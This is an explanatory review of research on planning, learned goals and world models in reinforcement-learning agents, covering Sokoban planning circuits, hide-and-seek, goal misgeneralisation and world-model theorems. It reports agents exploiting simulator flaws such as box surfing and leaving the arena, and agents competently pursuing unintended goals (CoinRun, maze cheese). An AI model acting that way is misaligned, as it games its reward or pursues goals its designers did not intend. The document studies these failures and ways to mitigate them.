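4. At a1, "down" and "right" suppress each other. In the real network's version of this puzzle, "down" reinforces itself slightly more and wins, and the kernels pass that choice along the route.
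5. To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it. The network therefore copies "box down" into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. Other channels pick out the agent's next move.

The same kernels that extend a good path can also erase a bad one. A wall at a3 gives "down" a negative value there, and the backward kernel passes that value up the path. In a made-up example, b is 0.5 and the value at the wall is −1, so "down" at a2 falls by 0.5, from 0.3 to −0.2. Its contribution to a1 then changes from 0.15 to −0.1, which lowers "down" at a1 from 0.5 to 0.25. "Right" at a1 is 0.4, so the agent switches to the other route.

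Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this on a larger board by making the negative values at a wall positive. The network kept its bad route and extended it through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same change prevented the neighbouring part of a path from fading, with a success rate of 85.1% in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure is lower partly because negative values in those channels are also used in the competition between directions.

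The kernels contain a small piece of a world model, because their weights encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction. Four more agents trained starting from different random weights developed similar path channels and kernels.

### Search, or heuristics that resemble it?

A sceptic could say that the agent has learned useful habits, such as "push boxes towards nearby targets" and "keep out of dead ends", and that researchers see search because they view the results as arrows. Accurate probes don't rule this out, and neither does the benefit of waiting, because a slow heuristic would also improve with more ticks.

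The corridor test is harder for the sceptic to explain, because the time needed grew with the length of the route. The circuit is harder still to explain, because it searches for a route in the ordinary sense, even though each step follows a simple local rule. Paths spread from square to square, negative values spread back from obstacles, and an alternative route takes over. The intervention at the wall also shows that rejecting a bad path depends on the mechanism the researchers identified.

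The evidence supports the view that the agent plans routes for individual boxes but uses something closer to heuristics to decide their order. It doesn't weigh up complete solutions as a chess program might. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two half-finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from the target. It chose the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter one. The network usually finds short routes only because they tend to connect first. The researchers also could not explain what determines when it switches between boxes, and moving the agent by one square sometimes changed its plan for no good reason.

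The result also depends on the setting. Sokoban suits a network whose memory is a grid, because each push affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a 24-block network with no memory, where the plan developed from layer to layer. But in a small version of Pac-Man, they found little evidence of the original "next entry" concept. They could read a form of the concept limited to the next 16 steps from the network, but they tested no interventions in that game.

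Bush and colleagues might have found representations of future moves only because they looked for them, but Du and Chung (2026) provide some evidence against this. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, they gave a team of AI research agents the Sokoban environment, a trained agent and the question of whether that agent plans, but no web access. Over three runs, the team recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 findings. It did best at finding representations of future moves and missed the bidirectional search. The evidence is limited because Chung co-wrote both papers and the first one may have been in the AI models' training data. However, other AI research systems using some of the same models recovered at most about a fifth of the findings, so recall alone is unlikely to explain the result.

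### Predicting change in a robot policy

Evidence for prediction in larger agents is weaker. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for it in OpenVLA, the robot policy from the studies of failure detection. OpenVLA was trained to imitate recorded robot actions, not to predict what the camera would see next, although they describe its training as policy-based reinforcement learning.

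The researchers averaged OpenVLA's encoding of each camera image into one list of numbers, e, and trained probes on its activations to predict the change

Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

over k steps. Predicting the change is harder than predicting the next image, which is nearly the same as the current one. On four sets of simulated tasks, the best probes had an r² of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead, rising to 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead. Probes that saw only the current image encoding did worse in every case. In an early version of OpenVLA the advantage was less consistent, so training probably added some of the information.

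Molinari and colleagues call this an internal world model, which goes further than their results. A world model should predict what different actions would do. Their probes predict what happens when the robot does what it normally does, and the activations may already contain information about its next movement. A probe could combine that movement with the current image without OpenVLA having computed any consequences. To separate the two explanations, researchers could start from the same scene, make the robot take different actions, and test whether its activations predict each result. Averaging over the image also prevented the researchers from testing interventions, so these representations meet the decoding condition and part of the controls condition. (Theorems on world models address what a capable agent must be able to predict.)

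### Subgoals that nobody labelled

A long plan is easier to build from larger pieces, such as "go to the blue square", than from single steps. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found that a sequence model can learn such pieces without labels. They trained models on recordings of expert agents visiting coloured places in a set order, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. The models learned to predict the next action, and in some versions the next observation too. The recordings contained no rewards and did not indicate which colour an agent was heading for.

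In the grid world, a linear probe could read the current subgoal from the model's activations. Its answers became more confident as the model saw more of the journey. The researchers then used the labels to train one controller U for each subgoal, which changes the activations e at a middle layer:

e′ = e + Ue

Switching on these controllers in the right order made the model complete longer journeys, with the colours in sequences that were not in its training data. The controllers needed labels, although the model they steered had learned without them.

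Next, Kobayashi and colleagues removed the labels. They froze the sequence model and added a second network, a metacontroller, to generate the controllers. At each step it mixes its previous controller code with a new proposal z̃:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

A β near 0 keeps the current controller and a β near 1 replaces it. The researchers trained the metacontroller to improve action prediction, with a penalty on how much information its codes carried, and gave it each whole recording as input, including future steps. The training included no labels for when the subgoals changed, but β came to stay near 0 and jump towards 1 at almost exactly those moments.

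These learned pieces made a hard reinforcement learning problem manageable. The agent received a reward only after visiting every colour in the right order, and the original sequence model did this by chance about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions failed to learn the task within a million episodes. The researchers also used reward to train a policy that chose controller codes instead of single actions, and made a new choice only when β signalled a switch. With this policy, the agent learned to complete most of the journeys.

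One comparison shows that the sequence model had already learned something useful about subgoals. When the researchers trained it together with the metacontroller from the start, β usually jumped once at the beginning and never again, and later reinforcement learning made almost no progress. The subgoal representations in the frozen model are therefore a by-product of its training, but the metacontroller is a module that the researchers added and then trained. They also built every task out of subgoals, which made subgoals useful to learn.

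The sequence model itself did not have to plan in these experiments. It inferred where an agent was heading and could produce the steps to get there, but the order of the colours came from the researchers' labels or from the later training on reward.

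## Learned goals and unexpected behaviour

An agent's learned goal is whatever its internals steer it towards. The Sokoban agent planned how to push boxes onto targets, which is what its designers rewarded, but training can also produce a goal that differs from the reward.

After training, the agent usually no longer receives the reward, so something else must steer it. A learned goal also differs from a goal that an observer attributes to the agent to predict its behaviour. Suppose the robot's dock was in the north-east room in every training episode, and the trained robot always heads there. "Reach the dock" and "reach the north-east room" predict its behaviour equally well. To find out which one steers the robot, a researcher has to move the dock or look inside the network.

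Behaviour that surprises the designers can have at least three sources. The robot might find a faster route that they had overlooked, which serves the reward and gives them what they wanted. It might discover that ramming a certain wall makes the simulator drop it into the dock, and so earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw. An agent rewarded for novelty also exploits a flaw when it stays in front of a source of random noise. Finally, if the designers move the dock, the robot might competently pursue the wrong goal, going efficiently to the north-east room where the dock used to be and earning nothing.

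### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each 240-step game. After that, the hiders gained a point at every step on which all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents could grip objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing directly for doing so. As the two teams trained against each other, they went through six strategies:

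| Strategy | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | At the start |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | After about 25 million games |
| Seekers climb in with ramps | About 75 million games later |
| Hiders lock the ramps far from the shelter | About 10 million games later |
| Seekers ride boxes to the shelter | After 380 million games in total |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | In response to the riding |

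The riding, which the researchers called box surfing, depended on a quirk of the simulator that let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box, grip the box, and push itself and the box across the arena. Quanta Magazine reported that the team had expected chasing, hiding and forts but not box surfing. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

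Box surfing belongs to two of the three categories. It served the intended reward, because the seekers found the hiders, but it used a movement the designers had not meant to allow. Baker and colleagues list it among several exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment. In another, hiders ran out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes.

In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and they found a new strategy that did not depend on faulty physics. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. Someone who thinks hiders shouldn't be able to push immobile seekers might call this a loophole in the rules. Whether a strategy counts as inventive or as an exploit partly depends on what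 the designers would have accepted.

No one rewarded the agents for using tools, but the designers' choices affected which strategies emerged. All six strategies appeared when the walls, boxes and starting positions were random, but only two appeared when there were no walls and everything else was fixed. During training, the critic saw the whole arena, including what the agents could not see. When Baker and colleagues removed this extra information, agents trained with the same amount of computing never got past using ramps.

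The agents' skill with boxes did not carry over well to new tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained them on five related tasks, and on three they did slightly better than agents that started from random weights. When the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they ended with the same reward as those agents but learned slightly more slowly, so if the hiders had a concept of a shelter, it did not help them much in retraining. On tasks that involved moving objects, agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages.

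### The same game with pretrained agents

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents based on GPT-6 Astra, a pretrained model from OpenAI. One hider played one seeker. The agents saw only first-person images, which another neural network generated from the simulator's geometry, and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its own play and added written lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. Hiders built a shelter within 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall within 50.

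The paper's abstract presents this as a large gain in learning efficiency over the millions of games in 2019, but the main text says that the counts do not give a direct ratio of efficiency. The 2019 agents started from random weights and had to learn how objects move, what a ramp can do and how to compete, although they received exact positions and velocities for the objects in view. The 2026 agents had to work from images, but pretraining had already given them general knowledge of objects, tools and geometry. The count of 20 games excludes everything the model learned beforehand. Its training data may even have included descriptions of the 2019 strategies, since that study was well known.

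The two studies therefore address different questions, because tool use in the 2019 study was a by-product of training on the game, while the agents in the 2026 study learned to apply knowledge they mostly already had.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Even the strangest strategies in hide-and-seek earned reward. By contrast, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stayed competent in a changed environment but stopped earning reward. They distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to pursue. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the two differ in new conditions and the agent competently pursues the behavioural objective. It can happen even if the reward is exactly right, and it differs from exploiting a faulty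 reward, which earns the agent a high score on that reward.

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The agent still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills.

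They then made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was heading for. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, so even parts of the same agent can generalise differently.

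Other experiments produced different wrong goals:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the top-right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, and sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

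In each case, training had not distinguished the intended goal from a simpler one. More varied training levels helped. When just 2% of CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

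"Competently pursues" needs a definition, or every failure could count as success at some odd goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first is the probability of the agent's path if it is pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards. The second is the path's probability if the agent is following some fixed rule d, which need not aim at anything. The η terms are the weights given in advance to each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and a first probability higher than the second. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 7% to one that got stuck. In larger environments, the sums soon become too large to compute. The test also uses only behaviour, so the result is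 still an attributed goal.

### Finding the maze agent's target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. They tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese split from the route to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply replaced the goal of reaching the cheese with the goal of reaching the corner.

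Using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the length of the route. The agent tended to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even if walls made the route long.

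About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found eleven with high activations at the cheese's location. They tested the eleven by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

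The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. This often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze, but it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

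Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as a representation of a goal. The cheese's location clearly meets the intervention condition for a concept, and it is a by-product, because nobody trained the network to report it. But the edit may just make the agent respond as if there were cheese at the new location, and a cheese-seeking agent would then go there without any change in its goal. Another of their interventions fits this reading. When they subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations, the agent often behaved as though there were no cheese. Adding the same difference did not make it seek cheese more. On this reading, the channels represent where the target is, and the way later layers use that information makes it a target.

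### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train an agent on one task and then on another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied what such an agent comes to pursue. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had only one stage of training, and 96 had a second stage in which the goal was a red or black object. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

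The agents could have chosen erratically, since training had never presented them with two rewarded objects at once. In fact, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers A to B with probability

σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the rest.

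Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour, and the cross had the strongest influence. Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred colour, so neither feature always has more influence. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

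Brown and Young's explanation, which they call latent policy gradients, reduces each agent to ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is φ·Sw, where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S describes how noticeable each feature is and how easily the agent confuses it with others. In the simplest case, a stage of training changes w just enough to bring the current goal's value up to a fixed level, 1/τ:

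w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

For example, let the fixed level be 2, start all values at 0, and suppose that features are equally noticeable and never confused. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 1 each. If the next goal is a black cross, "cross" already supplies 1 of the 2 points. Each of its features gains half of the missing point, so "cross" rises to 1.5 and "black" to 0.5, while "red" stays at 1. The red cross now has a total value of 2.5 and the black cross 2. Given a choice between them, the agent should pick the red cross about 62% of the time, even though it was trained most recently on the black one.

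Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 adjustable settings to 298 agents, including 190 trained with a distracting object in some mazes. Settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences in preferences. Brown and Young used one type of network and trained each agent from a single random starting point, so different features may be noticeable to other networks.

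### Training on the most revealing levels

If a wrong goal survives because few training levels penalise it, one remedy is to find those levels and use them more often. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), the researchers do this with regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level θ and the return that the policy π gets:

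G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and ordinary training may never correct such a small loss. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will pick that 1%, where the agent's loss can be as high as 1.

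Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each approach. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, some policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal afterwards. If training instead brings the policy's worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest possible value, the policy's return will also be within ε of the best possible on any mixture of those levels. The second theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level and that the adversary always finds the highest regret.

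Real adversaries are weaker, but they helped in most of the experiments. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels had cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% did, and some succeeded below that. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, ordinary training succeeded when 1% of the levels had it off the dish. The strongest method, which could edit levels and was given the best possible return on each, succeeded in every environment at every nonzero share of these rarer levels tested, down to 0.001%.

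In the keys-and-chests game, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to use the agent's own attempts to estimate the best possible return. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best return there. The approach also needs a way to produce levels that reveal the misgeneralised goal, and a reward that is correct on those levels. It therefore addresses misgeneralised goals but not flaws in the reward.

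### Mistaken belief or unintended goal?

An agent that goes the wrong way may have the right goal but a wrong idea of where things are. Suppose a robot's dock is to the west and the robot goes east. If its internal map puts the dock in the east, the move is sensible and the error is in the map. If the map places the dock correctly, the robot may be pursuing something else or may have planned badly. A researcher has to judge the move against both the robot's map and the real building to tell these cases apart.

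Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a complete text picture of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. They trained a non-linear probe to read the contents of every square from the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. The probe read roughly 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but was less reliable about walls.

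They then compared the model's moves with the optimal moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. This share was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. Many of the model's errors are therefore consistent with it having the correct goal but using a mistaken map.

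The evidence has weaknesses. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the decoded map explains its behaviour slightly less well than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred map to one location each for the agent and the goal. Agreement rose when they allowed several candidate locations, but this also makes chance matches more likely. Some wrong moves would also look right on an inaccurate map by chance, since several of the four moves can be optimal at once. An error that the map does not explain could come from a poor probe, especially in mazes, where the walls matter most.

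A separate test gave some evidence that the model goes after objects it doesn't need. When the researchers added a key with no door to open, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. But the probe had no category for keys, so they could not check whether the model represented the key as useless and went for it anyway, or mistakenly represented it as something it needed.

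Correcting the map inside the agent could separate the two explanations more directly, because an agent with a mistaken belief should then change course, while one with an unintended goal should carry on. In a preliminary test, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the represented position of the agent or the goal. Changing a single layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. They have therefore decoded a map that fits many of the model's moves, but have not yet shown that the model uses the map to choose them.

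## Must a capable agent model its world, or itself?

Researchers have found a board inside Othello-GPT and planned routes inside the Sokoban agent. Each result concerns one kind of agent, and another agent might manage the same task without a model. Several theorists have tried to prove something more general: that any agent good enough at enough tasks must contain a model of its world. Some also argue that it must contain a model of itself. The full argument has five steps:

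1. A capable agent can achieve many different goals, including long ones, almost as often as any agent could.
2. To choose well among such goals, it has to take account of how probable each result of each action is.
3. Its policy therefore contains the information needed to predict what its actions will do.
4. The agent represents this information and uses it to act.
5. The agent is part of its world, so a model of its world includes a model of itself.

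Recent theorems establish the first three steps under certain assumptions. They do not show that the agent uses the information or models itself.

### Brooks and the good regulator

Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Representation* that a robot doesn't need a central model. Brooks built robots from simple parallel processes, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, and reported that they worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. On this view the world is its own best model, because a robot that needs to know where a wall is can look. The wall-following robot in the twenty-five rooms works this way.

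Two decades earlier, Conant and Ashby had argued the opposite in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does. Their theorem states that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. In the abstract, they apply this to the living brain, which they say must model its environment to regulate efficiently for survival.

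Suppose a heating controller must keep a room at 20 °C and can observe whether the day is cold, mild or warm. If the right setting is high on cold days, low on mild days and off on warm days, the simplest perfect controller is a three-entry table that matches each kind of day with its setting. In that sense, the table copies the structure of the weather.

This is a weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that the regulator responds to each state of the system with one fixed action, and even that takes strong assumptions. If the building is so well insulated that "low" works every day, all three entries in the table are the same, and the table still counts as a model. The table also predicts nothing, including what would happen if the heating were on high on a warm day. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues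 (2025) add in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, although the original paper's title refers to every good regulator.

### Either-or goals

Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as an estimate of every transition probability, which is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone with these probabilities can simulate the environment.

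They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, always observes the current state, and never chooses at random. The twenty-five-room building meets these conditions if the robot can read each room's number. To give the robot something uncertain to learn, suppose the door east of room 7 sometimes sticks, so that a move east succeeds with probability 0.7.

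The agent receives its goals as instructions. A simple goal requires one of a given set of states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, such as "reach room 7, then reach the dock", and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. At δ = 0.2, if a perfect agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 64% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent was built or trained.

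The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose the robot has to try the sticky door ten times, returning to room 7 after each attempt. If its opening move is north, it succeeds if at most r attempts get through. If its opening move is south, it succeeds if more than r do. The robot cannot influence the door, so it should open with the more probable option:

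| r | At most r get through | More than r get through | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | South |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | South |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | North |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | North |

A perfect robot switches from south to north at r = 7, so someone who has never seen the door can infer that it opens about 70% of the time. An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the options are close. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. It could not switch at 5, because it would be choosing a 15% chance over an 85% chance, and 15% is much less than half of 85%.

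Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a full set of estimates P̂. Richens and colleagues prove that each satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error in the estimated probability is at most √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, if the agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0). At δ = 0.5, it is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.10. Competence at long goals can make up for a high failure rate. Even at δ = 0.99, the error is at most about 0.07 if the guarantee covers goals of depth 10,001.

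Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at n = 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The agent therefore need not have learned whether such an event is rare or impossible.

The theorem assumes this guarantee for every goal up to depth n, but the proof needs it only for a small set of either-or goals like the one about the door. Even that is a demanding requirement for a real agent. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the guarantee fails, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. At every depth, each agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest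 depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem does not apply to an agent that is competent only at immediate goals, such as "be in room 8 after the next move". The robot has to know that east is its best move from room 7. It does not need to know whether the door opens 70% or 95% of the time, because its choice is the same either way.

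Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate goals. They construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the value of a given transition probability, so that value cannot be inferred from its choices. With longer goals, the robot has to compare trying one door several times with taking a detour through others, and its best choice can depend on the probabilities.

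They conclude that a general agent cannot be trained without learning a world model, and they present this as an answer to Brooks, but it answers only part of his claim. A robot that follows walls to its dock has one goal and would fail at most others, so the theorem does not cover it. Brooks's office robots could likewise do their work without a model. The theorem shows that an agent that handles almost any long sequence of goals must have one.

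Adapting to new surroundings takes still more knowledge. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Suppose a lamp turns green in the same step as a lock opens. Transition probabilities do not show which one controls the other, and the robot can achieve its goals without knowing. But if someone removed the lamp, the robot would need to know which controls which to predict whether the lock would still open.

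### Random choices and hidden states

Many real agents choose partly at random and cannot observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For random policies, the failure rate has to be below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options would succeed half the time whatever the value of r. That is always at least half the best possible success rate, but we could learn nothing from its choices. Below 0.5, the estimates are only somewhat worse. With 100 attempts and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.07 at δ = 0 and 0.12 at δ = 0.4.

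Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent does not choose at random. One of these goals offers a choice between one success and several failures in a row. For a door that opens 30% of the time, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.34, and the probability of four is 0.24. A perfect agent will therefore choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. These two choices are enough to show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

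The extension to hidden states holds even if every room looks the same to the robot. The goals refer to the true rooms, so the robot can achieve "move east from room 7 ten times" without knowing it has. If it wanders at random, it will eventually succeed. The only decision that matters is its first move, and for that it has to know how often the door opens.

Cifuentes notes that the conclusion depends on phrasing goals this way. If the goals referred to the robot's observations instead, an optimal robot might know nothing about the building. A penalty for delay might also make the conclusion false, because random wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

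### What memory has to keep apart

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden states with goals that refer only to observations. A test specifies a sequence of moves, and the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow. The theorems also replace the guarantee on each separate goal with an average over goals. An agent's regret on a bet is the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses:

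regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Here w is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, and m is the distance between the observation's true probability and ½. If the observation has a probability of 0.8, then m = 0.3, and always betting the wrong way gives a regret of 0.75. An agent that averages a regret of 0.03 on such bets can bet the wrong way at most 4% of the time. When m is near zero, the bet is almost a coin toss, so an agent can have low regret even if it often bets the wrong way.

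The same formula shows what the agent's memory must contain. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the east door opens 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. If the robot has the same memory in both rooms, it has to bet the same way in both. Whatever mixture of bets it chooses, its regret averages 0.375 over the two rooms. To do better, it must remember something about its route that distinguishes the two rooms.

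This agrees with Allchin's experiments, in which agents that earned nearly the best possible reward almost always represented the hidden state. It also fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that Othello networks tend to group together boards that have the same legal moves, since a network doesn't need to tell them apart to predict legal moves.

An agent can tell histories apart without knowing the probabilities. It should make the same bet whether an observation has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that, in general, the probability cannot be recovered from such bets. Recovering it requires a richer set of goals, in which the agent chooses between the test and lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning range from 5% to 95%, a perfect agent's choices reveal each probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

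Nayebi also shows that two agents must have equivalent memories if both have almost no regret on the same tests and neither keeps any distinction that the tests do not require. Trained networks can easily keep unnecessary information, as position traces in random networks show, so the result does not settle whether separately trained Go players share concepts.

### Is the model in the agent or in the interpretation?

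Virgo and colleagues prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator, but their version makes the model depend on an observer. The observer chooses which combinations of agent state x and environment state y count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set R of good combinations that the agent and environment, once in it, never leave. The observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent:

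ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The observer can interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany x. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C, and its heater is never on above 23 °C. The observer can interpret the state "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 23 °C. The theorem shows that beliefs defined this way always change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading they still include every possibility that a careful reasoner could not rule out.

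A doorstop also satisfies the theorem. It has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with every clue. The theorem applies to both, and they leave how to measure the difference for later work.

The observer decides less in the method of Richens and colleagues, because the agent's choices determine the estimated probabilities, which can be right or wrong about the environment. But the observer still supplies the list of states and assumes that the agent is pursuing the goal it was given. If the agent's beliefs are mistaken, it may fail too many goals for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues show that their method can also recover mistaken beliefs, but only if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. This result therefore assumes that the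 agent has a model.

### Does the agent use what its choices reveal?

A year's timetable of sunrises contains enough information to work out the latitude of the place it was made for, but it doesn't use latitude to produce the times. An agent's policy might likewise contain transition probabilities that the agent doesn't use. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

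An extreme case is an agent that looks up every answer in a table, where its designers have stored the best opening move they worked out for each either-or goal. Anyone could recover the transition probabilities from its choices, although the agent computes nothing with them. The robot has 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 combinations of room, move and next room. At ten attempts per goal, r can take eleven values, so the table would need 27,500 answers, few enough to store easily.

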